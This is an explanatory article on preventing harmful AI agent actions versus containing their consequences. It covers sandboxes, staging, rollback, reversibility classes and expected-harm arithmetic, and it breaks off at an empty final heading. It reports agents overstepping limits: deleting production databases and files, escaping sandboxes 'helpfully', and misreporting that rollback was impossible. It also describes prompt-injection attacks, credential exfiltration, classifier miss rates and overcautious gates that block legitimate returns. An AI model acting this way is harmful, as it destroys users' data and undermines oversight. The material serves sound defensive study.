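# Preventing harmful AI agent actions versus containing their consequences

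## Agent actions and the points at which harm can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Its tools may let it run commands on a computer, edit files, change a database or send messages. An agent's mistake can therefore do damage, such as deleting a file, before anyone has seen it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. People who run agents can check each action before it runs and stop the bad ones, or they can accept that some bad actions will run and limit the damage.

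The owner of a small online shop might hand its upkeep to an agent that edits the shop's code, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on its server, changes the order database and emails customers. These abilities are all useful, but each can go wrong in a different way.

### How an agent acts

The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a single request to do something, such as run a command or send a message. A program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, returns the results and applies permissions.

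*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model either writes a final reply or requests a tool call, which the harness executes before appending the output to the prompt and querying the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final reply, which can take hundreds of calls. A request for Codex's shell tool is a short structured record with a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit.

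Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in its agent toolkit documentation a session in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. Throughout the session, the model only issues requests, and the harness carries them out. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests to read two files, and afterwards to edit one of them and run the tests again. The tests pass, and the model writes a closing message.

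Protections can be placed in the harness because the agent's actions pass through it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four things a program must have to count as a harness: a loop, a tool interface, some management of the text the model sees, and control mechanisms, meaning limits and checks that operate during the task. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the harness can check permissions, apply rules, validate the details of the request or wait for a person's approval before a tool runs. Afterward, it can clean up the output or start a verification step.

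The loop continues after the harness denies a call. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. It may therefore attempt a denied deletion again a few steps later, using a different command.

Most actions in a long agent run change nothing that matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent was using an administrator's account on the company chat. It renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 agent actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. There was no attacker,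 and the agent was trying to do its job.

### One command, four moments

The shop's owner complains that the order page has become slow. The agent finds hundreds of stale orders in the database and an old maintenance script, and proposes the shell command `python cleanup_orders.py --older-than 90`. The script deletes every order with no activity for ninety days. The owner has forgotten that it also emails each affected customer about the cancellation. Of the 412 orders it would delete, 30 are pre-orders that customers have already paid for.

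A person or system can stop harm from an agent's command at four points: before the command runs, while it runs, before its effects are committed, and afterwards.

Before the command runs, the harness can compare it with a list of rules, pass it to a classifier (here, a second model that labels commands as safe or unsafe) or ask the owner. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for automatic checks before execution because the operator can recover from the refusal of a valid action but may never recover from a bad action that nobody noticed. However, these checks have little information to work with. The command line contains no reference to emails or pre-orders, so a check that reads only the command line cannot find them.

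The action also has to wait until the check is finished. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety test for agents in shared workspaces, records a run in which Claude Opus 5 requested both running an untrusted helper program and inspecting it in the same message. The model gave its warning after both results were in. By then the program had already downloaded and run a remote script, but the agent still got full marks for the task.

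Once the harness starts the command, the operating system can confine it. A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network addresses and credentials an agent can reach. Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code contrasts sandboxing with permission checks, which rely on the text of the command and, in one mode, a classifier's assessment of it. The sandbox restricts the running process, so it applies whatever the model chose to run, even if an allowed command "does more than its name suggests". The limits described in OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the equivalent page for Codex, also apply to any program that a command starts. If the shop's sandbox has no route to the mail server, the 412 emails fail, even though nobody foresaw them. The deletions still go ahead, because the agent needs write access to the order database for its work.

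The next chance to stop harm comes before the effects commit, meaning before they become permanent or visible outside the protected system. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a local change as committed when the system promotes it to the real workspace. An external effect, which reaches a person or service outside the system that rollback covers, commits when the system dispatches it. If the harness runs the script directly on the live server, every deletion and email commits as it happens. To create a gap between running and committing, the operator has to stage the effects, which means keeping them provisional until something or someone accepts them. For example, the script could run on a copy of the order table while its emails wait in an outbox. The owner would then be able to review the 412 cancellations, including those of paid pre-orders, instead of just a line of code.

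Afterwards, the shop can restore the order table from a snapshot, a saved copy of its state. This is rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state and discards the changes made since. The shop can't do this with the emails because, as Wang and colleagues put it, "a test database can be reset, but a sent message stays sent." That leaves compensation, a new action that offsets one that can't be undone. The owner could, for example, apologize and refund anyone whose pre-order the shop can no longer fill.

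Repair also requires a saved copy that includes whatever changed. Claude Code keeps checkpoints of the files it edits, but Anthropic warns that they do not track files modified by shell commands, so rewinding would not undo a script's changes to those files. Somebody must also notice that something needs repair. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that something flagged a deviation in 31% of them, but the response never removed the faulty state. Most of the runs were question-answering tasks, and a language model annotated them, so the percentage may not carry over to a shop. The result still gives little reason to rely on agents to find their own mistakes.

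Chen and colleagues sort existing protections along much the same timeline, but add a stage for training and prompt filtering before the agent has planned anything. They point out that early protections can block an effect before it does damage, while later ones can inspect more of what the agent did but may be too late to prevent it. The shop's owner learns exactly what the script does only after it has run. Staging is meant to get around this by letting the script run and delaying the consequences.

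### Screening and containment

Screening means deciding, before an action runs, whether to allow it. Containment means limiting or reversing the effects of actions without needing to judge each one correctly beforehand. The rule list, the classifier and the owner's approval are forms of screening. The sandbox, the staged emails, the snapshot and the refund are forms of containment.

The distinction predates most current products. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) contrasted "pre-facto" validation, where a person checks a proposed action, with "post-facto" validation, where the action runs and the person judges its result. They argued that judging the result is often much easier because reading code is hard. But letting unchecked actions run is risky, so they added an undo feature, and "damage confinement" for actions that can't be undone. Their example of confinement is an email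 assistant that has permission to read messages but not to send them.

A sandbox, like that permission, is in place long before the assistant does anything. It still counts as containment rather than prevention because its protection does not depend on judging the action at hand correctly. If the screen passes the clean-up script, it offers no further protection. The sandbox puts the same limits on the script as on a harmless listing of files, so the emails fail whether or not anyone suspected the script. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the shift as supervising what the agent is "able to do" instead of what it does. Someone must still decide beforehand which files and addresses to open, and can decide badly, but they make that decision once for all commands instead of having to judge each one correctly.

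Real products mix screening with containment. When a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to contact an address that is not on the approved list, the harness may, depending on the settings, ask the user whether to allow it. The sandbox boundary is a form of containment, and the user's decision is a form of screening. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. OpenAI describes the two as "different controls that work together". According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company runs its own agents this way, letting everyday low-risk actions through and stopping riskier ones for review. Staging also involves a judgement, because someone must accept or reject the provisional effects at the end. It therefore makes more sense to classify each part of a product by what it does than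 to put the whole product in one category.

### Expected harm

Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Splitting the likelihood once more, into what the agent attempts and what the screen misses, gives a formula:

expected harm = number of harmful actions attempted × miss rate × damage left after containment

The number of attempts covers a fixed period, such as a year. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the screen lets through. The damage is an average per action, in money or any other suitable unit.

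Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place, provides a realistic miss rate. Anthropic reports that the classifier lets through about 17% of overeager actions, which are steps an agent takes to finish its task that go beyond what the user authorised. This figure does not measure how often attacks get through. If the shop's agent attempts 100 harmful actions a year, and they would cost an average of $600 each after containment if they ran, the expected harm at this miss rate is 100 × 0.17 × $600, or $10,200 a year.

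Screening reduces the miss rate, and containment reduces the average damage. Because the formula multiplies these factors, halving either one halves the total. A screen that misses 8.5% of attempts brings the total to $5,100, as does a snapshot routine that cuts the average damage to $300. Doing both brings it to $2,550. Training, clearer instructions and narrower tasks reduce the remaining factor, the number of attempts.

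Screening can also raise that number, because a refused agent often tries another way, and one harmful intention may produce several attempts. If the agent tried five versions of a blocked action, and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. Real retries are unlikely to be independent, since the same classifier screens five similar commands, but a miss rate per action can still understate the chance that a persistent agent gets a harmful action through.

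The formula also leaves out how much protection disrupts useful work. A screen that blocked every action would reduce expected harm to zero, but the shop could no longer operate. The false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that a screen stops, measures this disruption. Anthropic puts it at roughly 0.4% of commands for auto mode.

A deeper problem is that multiplying averages assumes the factors are unrelated. Suppose that 90 of the shop's 100 harmful attempts would cost $100 each and the other ten $5,100 each. The average is still $600, and the formula still gives $10,200. If the 17 actions that slip through are all small ones, the real loss is $1,700. If they are eight large ones and nine small, it is $41,700. The miss rate is 17% in both cases. Written out in full, the formula needs another term:

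expected harm = attempts × (average miss rate × average damage + covariance of the two)

The covariance is positive when the actions a screen tends to miss are also the ones that do the most damage. There is good reason to expect this relation. For example, the clean-up script slips past a screen because its command line hides what it does, which also makes it less likely that anyone thought to keep the script away from the mail server. Averaging the damage over only the actions that got through would make the simple formula exact, but the damage figure would then apply only to that screen and would change whenever the screen did. A single fault may also defeat both the screen and the containment, and this needs separate tests.

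Even a correct average doesn't show how the harm is spread. Wang and colleagues use the standard calculation for long runs, which gives an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time less than an even chance of a flawless run after 69 steps. They caution that this is only a baseline, because agents sometimes recover and errors are not independent. They cite an older GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If the three factors stay the same, this kind of clustering doesn't change the expected total, but the shop's $10,200 of harm may all occur in one afternoon.

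## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

How much damage remains after containment depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. The shop's owner can restore a deleted order table but cannot recall a sent email. Before running the agent, an operator can list its possible actions and sort most of them this way.

### Three classes

Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, suggests listing the damaging actions that the agent's tools and permissions make possible, then asking whether anyone can undo each one. The list should cover everything the agent could do, not just what its owner expects it to do. The shop's agent has a shell, so it can run any program its account is allowed to run, including one that deletes the backups.

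Each action on the list then goes into one of three classes:

- An action is restorable if the operator can return everything it affected to exactly the earlier state.
- It is open to compensation if no exact return exists, but a new action can reach an acceptable state at a known cost.
- It is irreversible if neither is possible, or if the cost would be prohibitive.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) define the first two formally in *Revisable by Design*. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that running *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world unchanged, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. A compensable action has no inverse, but some other action leaves the world acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. They conclude that a better model cannot reduce what it takes to undo an action already taken, and that only different tools can, such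 as a booking service with a cancel function. This follows from the definitions, and it means an operator can often move an action into a milder class by changing the tool.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels, adding one for actions with no effect and one for actions that are hard to recover from, where recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. An operator with only three classes should probably count hard-to-recover actions as irreversible until someone has tried the recovery. Three of the paper's rules apply to any such scheme. The operator should classify each call rather than the tool, since one database tool can both read a row and delete a table. A call with several effects belongs in the class of its worst one. Any unclassified call counts as irreversible.

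The labels are less certain than they look. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 agent tools with AI assistance. They judged that 333 of the tools change nothing, and labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible and only 31 restorable. One of them then reviewed a sample that included all 31 restorable tools, kept that label for one, and moved the other 30 to a more severe class. The reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review was not independent, but "restorable" is clearly the least trustworthy label. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who had the authority to reverse it.

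### What undo requires

Even with an undo command, an action can be undone only if someone saved the earlier state, there is a working way to restore it, and someone notices the harm in time, while the saved copy still exists.

Vanlightly describes a case where nobody had saved the earlier state. A user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move command then destroyed a file. A move can normally be undone by moving the file back, but these files no longer existed. Copying them beforehand would have saved them, but sorting the actions would not have caught the problem, because the classes describe what a call does when it works as requested.

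The method for undoing an action must also be complete, and the operator must have the authority to use it. An audit log may hold every old value even though nobody has permission to restore them. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit in Git, the version-control system most programmers use. It normally worked, but undoing a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

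Restoring the old state can also destroy good work done since. In file tests by the same authors, a colleague edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the whole file from its snapshot erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions instead kept the edit in the four cases where the two changes were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both had changed the same line, and the merge procedure stopped without changing the file. The cases were small variants of one made-up file, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The shop would have this problem whenever new orders arrived between the snapshot and the restore.

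An agent that can reach data can often reach its backup too. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the cloud provider, Railway, stored backups on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. Git has a similar weakness because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

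The agent itself is a poor judge of whether an action can be undone. When an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, it told the customer that rollback was impossible. Vanlightly reports that the customer tried it anyway and got the data back.

### Why reading a secret is irreversible

Zhai and colleagues classify reading a file as an action that never needs undoing, because it leaves the world unchanged. They also treat anything the agent learns as removable, since the operator can delete text from its context. That reasoning is fine for a product description but not for the password to the shop's mail server.

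When the agent reads the password, the harness adds it to the prompt. If the model runs on another company's servers, the password has already left the shop's machine. The agent may later copy it into a log, a code file or a message, and deleting it from the context doesn't remove those copies. The owner can change the password to prevent further use, but that doesn't undo anything someone has already done with it. If the secret is a customer's home address, the owner can't issue a replacement. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a system has to control such reads before they happen. The paper's experimental filesystem, YoloFS, can ask the user first.

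A less strict option is to let the agent read and to treat whatever it sends afterwards as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that does this by requiring approval, once a session has read any data, for any call that could carry data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, some of which contained prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads. In 29 runs, the attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The guard would have paused that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that pauses every write. The extra 11 all depend on counting a web page visit as a possible leak. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have requested approval only slightly more often than the rule, 1,904 times compared with 1,895.

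### When undo expires

An action that can be undone at first may later become irreversible. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shell that takes requests in ordinary language and lets users undo the resulting commands much later, because a user who did not write the commands may not notice a mistake until many operations afterwards. The shell applies each change directly to the real files and keeps the old versions. These take up disk space, so the system may discard the oldest when space runs low, and the user can then no longer undo the commands that changed them.

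Online services also set deadlines for undoing actions. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that a service should provide an "undo stub", a matching undo function, for each function it offers. Each response would also include an "undo context" that lists the limits on undoing, such as a time limit. If the service relies on other services, it would combine their limits with its own and pass on the earliest deadline. Suppose the shop's agent orders stock through a purchasing service, which books a courier and pays a supplier. If the courier accepts cancellations for two hours and the supplier for a day, the agent could undo the whole order for two hours. This is a proposal, so for now the shop's owner would have to look up the deadlines.

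PocketOS's provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the deleted database. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before making deletions permanent. That delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and an owner who looks at old orders once a week would usually be too late. It therefore helps to list each class of action with the deadline for undoing it.

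### The shop's actions

Emails are hard to classify. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as open to compensation, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. The difference matters less once the operator considers what harm the email could do. A correction can repair a false statement but can't undo the disclosure of someone's address to a stranger, so the table lists these two kinds of email separately.

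| Action | Class | Way back | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the shop's code | Restorable | Put back the saved version | Nobody saved a version before the edit |
| Delete stale orders | Restorable | Restore the order table and add back newer orders | The agent can also delete the snapshot |
| Order stock from a supplier | Open to compensation | Cancel and pay the fee | The cancellation deadline passes |
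| Email a customer about a cancelled order | Open to compensation | Send a correction, with a refund if necessary | The email includes another customer's details |
| Run the clean-up script | Open to compensation | Restore the orders and write to all 412 customers | The script stops sending emails, which makes it restorable |
| Read the mail server's password | Irreversible | None, though a new password limits later misuse | The file holds only a dummy password |
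| Email the customer list to a stranger | Irreversible | None | The email waits in an outbox for approval |
| Delete the only backups | Irreversible | None | A second copy exists beyond the agent's reach |

### Deriving the recovery before the action

The weakness of a fixed table is that the same call may be reversible in one state of the system and not in another. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a recovery sequence each time an agent proposes a change. A person writes an entry beforehand for each tool that changes something. The entry can name an exact inverse, a reversal that works only under a stated condition, or a compensation with a stated loss. It can also record that the tool uses up something irreplaceable or has an external effect.

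When the agent proposes a call, the gate reconstructs the current state from the database and the record of past calls. It then searches the entries for steps that would reverse the proposal, working backwards from the last action, and scores each step between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the person's confidence in the entry. A conditional reversal also scores *w*, or zero if its condition fails. A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), and the remaining two kinds of entry score zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. Suppose the shop's agent could cancel a stock order for a fee, and the owner set *w* at 0.95 and the loss at 0.1. The score would be 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the order would go ahead. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76, and the gate would block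 the order.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six small and mid-sized models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward, the benchmark's measure of success, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. For the retailer, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24. The gate kept blocking returns and exchanges there because it classed them as external effects, although these are what a retailer's customers ask for. An irreversible action can still be the right one, so a gate that treats irreversible actions as wrong will block a lot of legitimate work.

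It is also unclear whether the search for a recovery sequence helped. In one variant, the gate accepted only exact inverses. The airline's entries contained none, so the gate refused almost every change, but reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The gate never runs the recovery sequence it finds, so a wrong entry could go unnoticed until someone needed to undo an action. No one labeled the 1,745 refused calls as harmful or harmless, and reward doesn't measure prevented harm. The method does provide a written reason for each refusal, which a person can check.

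### What happened in 290 reported cases

Zhong and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often people recover in practice. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files, leaving out duplicates and cases where the user explicitly requested the destructive action. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated impact. They settled the labels by working through 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

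Of the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Among the cases where it was clear whether recovery was possible, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups, and 31% were easy to fix, for instance with a single Git command. Since leaks are a small part of the total, much of the permanent loss must have come from overwrites and deletions, which a surviving copy could have reversed.

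Where the reports made it clear whether and when users noticed that something had gone wrong, 83% noticed at once, 10% later and 8% never. The agents did much worse, and in 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as though nothing had happened.

These percentages cover only cases that people chose to report. Nobody counted the runs that went well, so the survey can't be used to estimate the chance of harm in a run or to tell which product is safest. Somebody who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to report it, so the unrecoverable share of all accidents is probably lower than the 40% found here. The share of harm that victims don't notice is probably higher than 8%, because they can't report it and the cases in the survey came from security researchers. The survey covers only files on users' own machines, and not emails, payments or supplier orders,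 where the shop would find mistakes hardest to undo.

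## Matching the protection to the threat

The shop's agent might delete the order table because it mistook the table for a test copy, because it assumed the owner would approve, or because it followed instructions in a customer's message. A snapshot restores the table in every case, but a screen has to detect signs that the deletion is wrong, and those signs depend on the cause.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of dangerous actions: an overeager agent, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic argues that the defence against all four is to block the action. But a classifier can block only the actions it recognises, and Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier to overeager actions and mistakes because it had real examples of those. The list also omits users who misuse the agent, harmful code that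 the agent runs unknowingly, and harm that builds up over many steps.

Mistakes are probably much more common than attacks. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports and traced 130 at least partly to the model choosing a wrong action, and 21 to prompt injection. The reports probably undercount unnoticed theft, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Honest mistakes

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I'm to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

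A screen can catch this only if it has information that identifies the real database. Auto mode's classifier may lack that information because it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls. Other mistakes are visible in the command itself. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which "~" stands for in the shell. A rule against deleting home directories could have blocked this if it interpreted "~" the same way.

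A boundary works regardless of what the agent misunderstood. If the agent holds only the test database's password, it can't destroy the real database. Rollback also suits mistakes, because the agent isn't trying to hide the damage or reach the backups, but the backups have to work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that deleted a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from the surviving raw footage. TV4, which commissioned the show, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Whatever the agent's reason for the deletion, that is a fair description of the backup failure, because nobody had made sure the backup was working.

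### Overeager actions

Whether a deletion is overeager depends on what the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts unauthorised reading of sensitive files as overeager, as well as unauthorised changes. In one of its scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code deleted all five files.

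The researchers built 500 scenarios and ran four coding agents about 7,500 times. When they removed a paragraph stating what the user had consented to, the share of Claude Code runs with an overeager action rose from 0% to 17.1% on matched scenarios. (This is unrelated to the 17% of overeager actions that auto mode's classifier misses.) The harness also made a large difference. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product and the wording. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates. The shop's owner could therefore prevent many overeager actions by stating what is off limits, although users rarely think of everything.

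A screen has to compare the action with what the user authorised, which a list of dangerous commands can't do. When Anthropic examined actions its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misclassified something the user said as consent. A boundary can't check authorisation either. The credentials were in the folder that the user wanted tidied, so any sandbox that allowed the task would also have allowed their deletion. A snapshot of the folder would have restored them. Boundaries do limit what an overeager agent can do, but they have to withstand its attempts to finish the task, and Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to do so.

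### Careless, deceived and malicious users

Users can switch off protections they find annoying. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, actions ran without review because the user had turned on automatic approval. One user of Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Protections that work without the user's attention, such as automatic snapshots, are the most useful against carelessness.

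In February 2026, Anthropic tested what happens when an attacker deceives the user. In a controlled internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like an ordinary work request but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often this kind of deception succeeds in general.

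Anthropic's classifiers and other model-based defences check whether an action fits what the user wants, based mainly on what the user types. Here the harmful instruction was in the user's own message, so the user appeared to want the credentials sent. Detecting the problem would have required evidence that the employee hadn't written or understood the instruction, and the session contained none. Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. A network boundary could have blocked the transfer, and a file boundary could have kept the credentials out of reach, but rollback could not have retrieved them once they were sent.

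A screen can also apply some rules regardless of what the user wants. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, and a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. With such a rule, the classifier doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, but it must still recognise the transfer.

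When a user is malicious, the victim is usually a third party. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers hid their purpose from the model and divided the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying victims, but by then the agent had extracted private data.

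Sandboxes and snapshots on the attackers' own computers would not have protected the victims, because the attackers controlled them. Protection against a malicious user has to be under someone else's control, such as the model's provider, the user's employer or the target. The shop's owner can limit a dishonest employee by giving the agent an account that can't export the customer list and that only the owner can change.

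### Prompt injection

After the February exercise, researchers shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. An agent could then have encountered the prompt as a prompt injection, without any user typing it.

In that case the user's request becomes useful evidence. If the shop's owner asks for a faster order page and the agent tries to send the customer list to a stranger, a classifier can detect the mismatch without reading the planted instructions. Anthropic keeps tool results from its classifier so that text in them can't influence the decision. A separate probe scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

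Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well its products resist such attacks. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, on the product versions available on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with automatic review, succeeded in 5.83% of attempts.

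The evaluation can't show much about what auto mode adds, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. With permission checks switched off, the average attack success rate was 0.09%. Automatic review made a visible difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without it.

Zero successes also leave some uncertainty. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate on attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are far from independent. If every run of a scenario had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

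The evaluation used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so it did not test the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Its attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than the models or the classifier under test. A real attacker can keep adjusting an attack after it fails. Anthropic reports that, on another benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) called for more independent confirmation and recommended keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm if an attacker gained control.

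Such a boundary limits the damage even when the injection works, although data can still leave through a permitted service. Rollback can restore altered files, but the snapshot must predate any injected text saved in the agent's memory or project files. Otherwise, the agent will read that text again after the restore.

### Harmful code in the workspace

The agent can also do harm by following a sensible request exactly. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it removes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in the project defines what the clean-up step does. As with the shop's clean-up script, the command alone doesn't show the difference.

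The study measured this with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any screen, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode. The agent and the classifier both ran on models from other companies, so these results don't measure auto mode as Anthropic deploys it, but a different model would lack the same information.

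Making a screen stricter also blocks more safe actions. Another classifier, which received the whole conversation, cut the harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Combining screening with staging reduced both figures. When each command first ran in a sealed container and the same classifier received a report of the effects, harm fell to 7.8% and the classifier blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

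All the harm in this test was to files, which a snapshot could restore. Code that steals a password is worse. If the screen misses it, only a boundary that hides the password or blocks the outgoing connection helps. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package installed during ordinary work. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on auto mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported later that month and says works 80% of the time. Willison and Rehberger both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no personal credentials.

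### An agent with harmful aims

An agent that deliberately pursued harmful aims could choose actions that look harmless, so a screen that judges actions would have little to detect. Measured miss rates are also less reliable for this threat, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and Anthropic has seen Claude models identify the benchmark they were running on.

Anthropic reports that it doesn't currently see misaligned models in practice, so the case for protection is based on what such an agent could do rather than on past incidents. Anthropic suggests that monitoring a model's written reasoning could reveal intentions that its actions don't. A boundary works regardless of the agent's intentions, as long as the agent can't change it. Rollback would require snapshots that the agent can't change, and someone would also have to notice damage that the agent had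 reason to hide.

### Harm built from small steps

Some harm comes from a combination of actions. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that, while investigating a service failure, reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they may expose the key. A filter looking for the key could miss the leak, because the final message might not contain it in its original form.

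The researchers built 45 risky workflows, five for each of nine kinds of existing defence, and tested imitations of those defences on them. The imitations stopped 14 workflows before any lasting effect, detected five afterwards and missed 26. The researchers' own system, Cordon, stopped all 45 by checking the whole task before releasing its effects. Because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of failure that Cordon addresses, the result shows a gap in existing defences but not how often that gap causes harm.

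A screen that follows the whole run can stop it at the wrong time. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, mostly older ones, on 1,139 simulated runs in which danger develops gradually. The model had to stop the run after the first warning sign but before the harm became irreversible, and identify the type of danger. The best model, GPT-4o, did this in 40.74% of cases. On average, the models stopped the run too early in 47% of cases, which in practice would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Many of the open-weight models also relied on alarming words, and did much worse when the researchers replaced these with neutral ones.

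*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a monitor that uses the agent model's internal activations to detect when new information is steering the run towards harm. The monitor adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per monitored step, compared with about 6.7 seconds for a method that simulates possible future actions. Operators need access to those activations to use it, and companies selling closed models don't usually provide that access.

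A boundary can sometimes limit total damage without detecting a pattern. If the shop's agent may refund up to $50 at a time, 200 permitted refunds can cost $10,000. A daily limit of $500 stops the agent after ten $50 refunds, even if each one looks reasonable. Rollback needs a snapshot from before the first harmful step, because one taken just before the last step would include most of the damage.

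### Catastrophic harm

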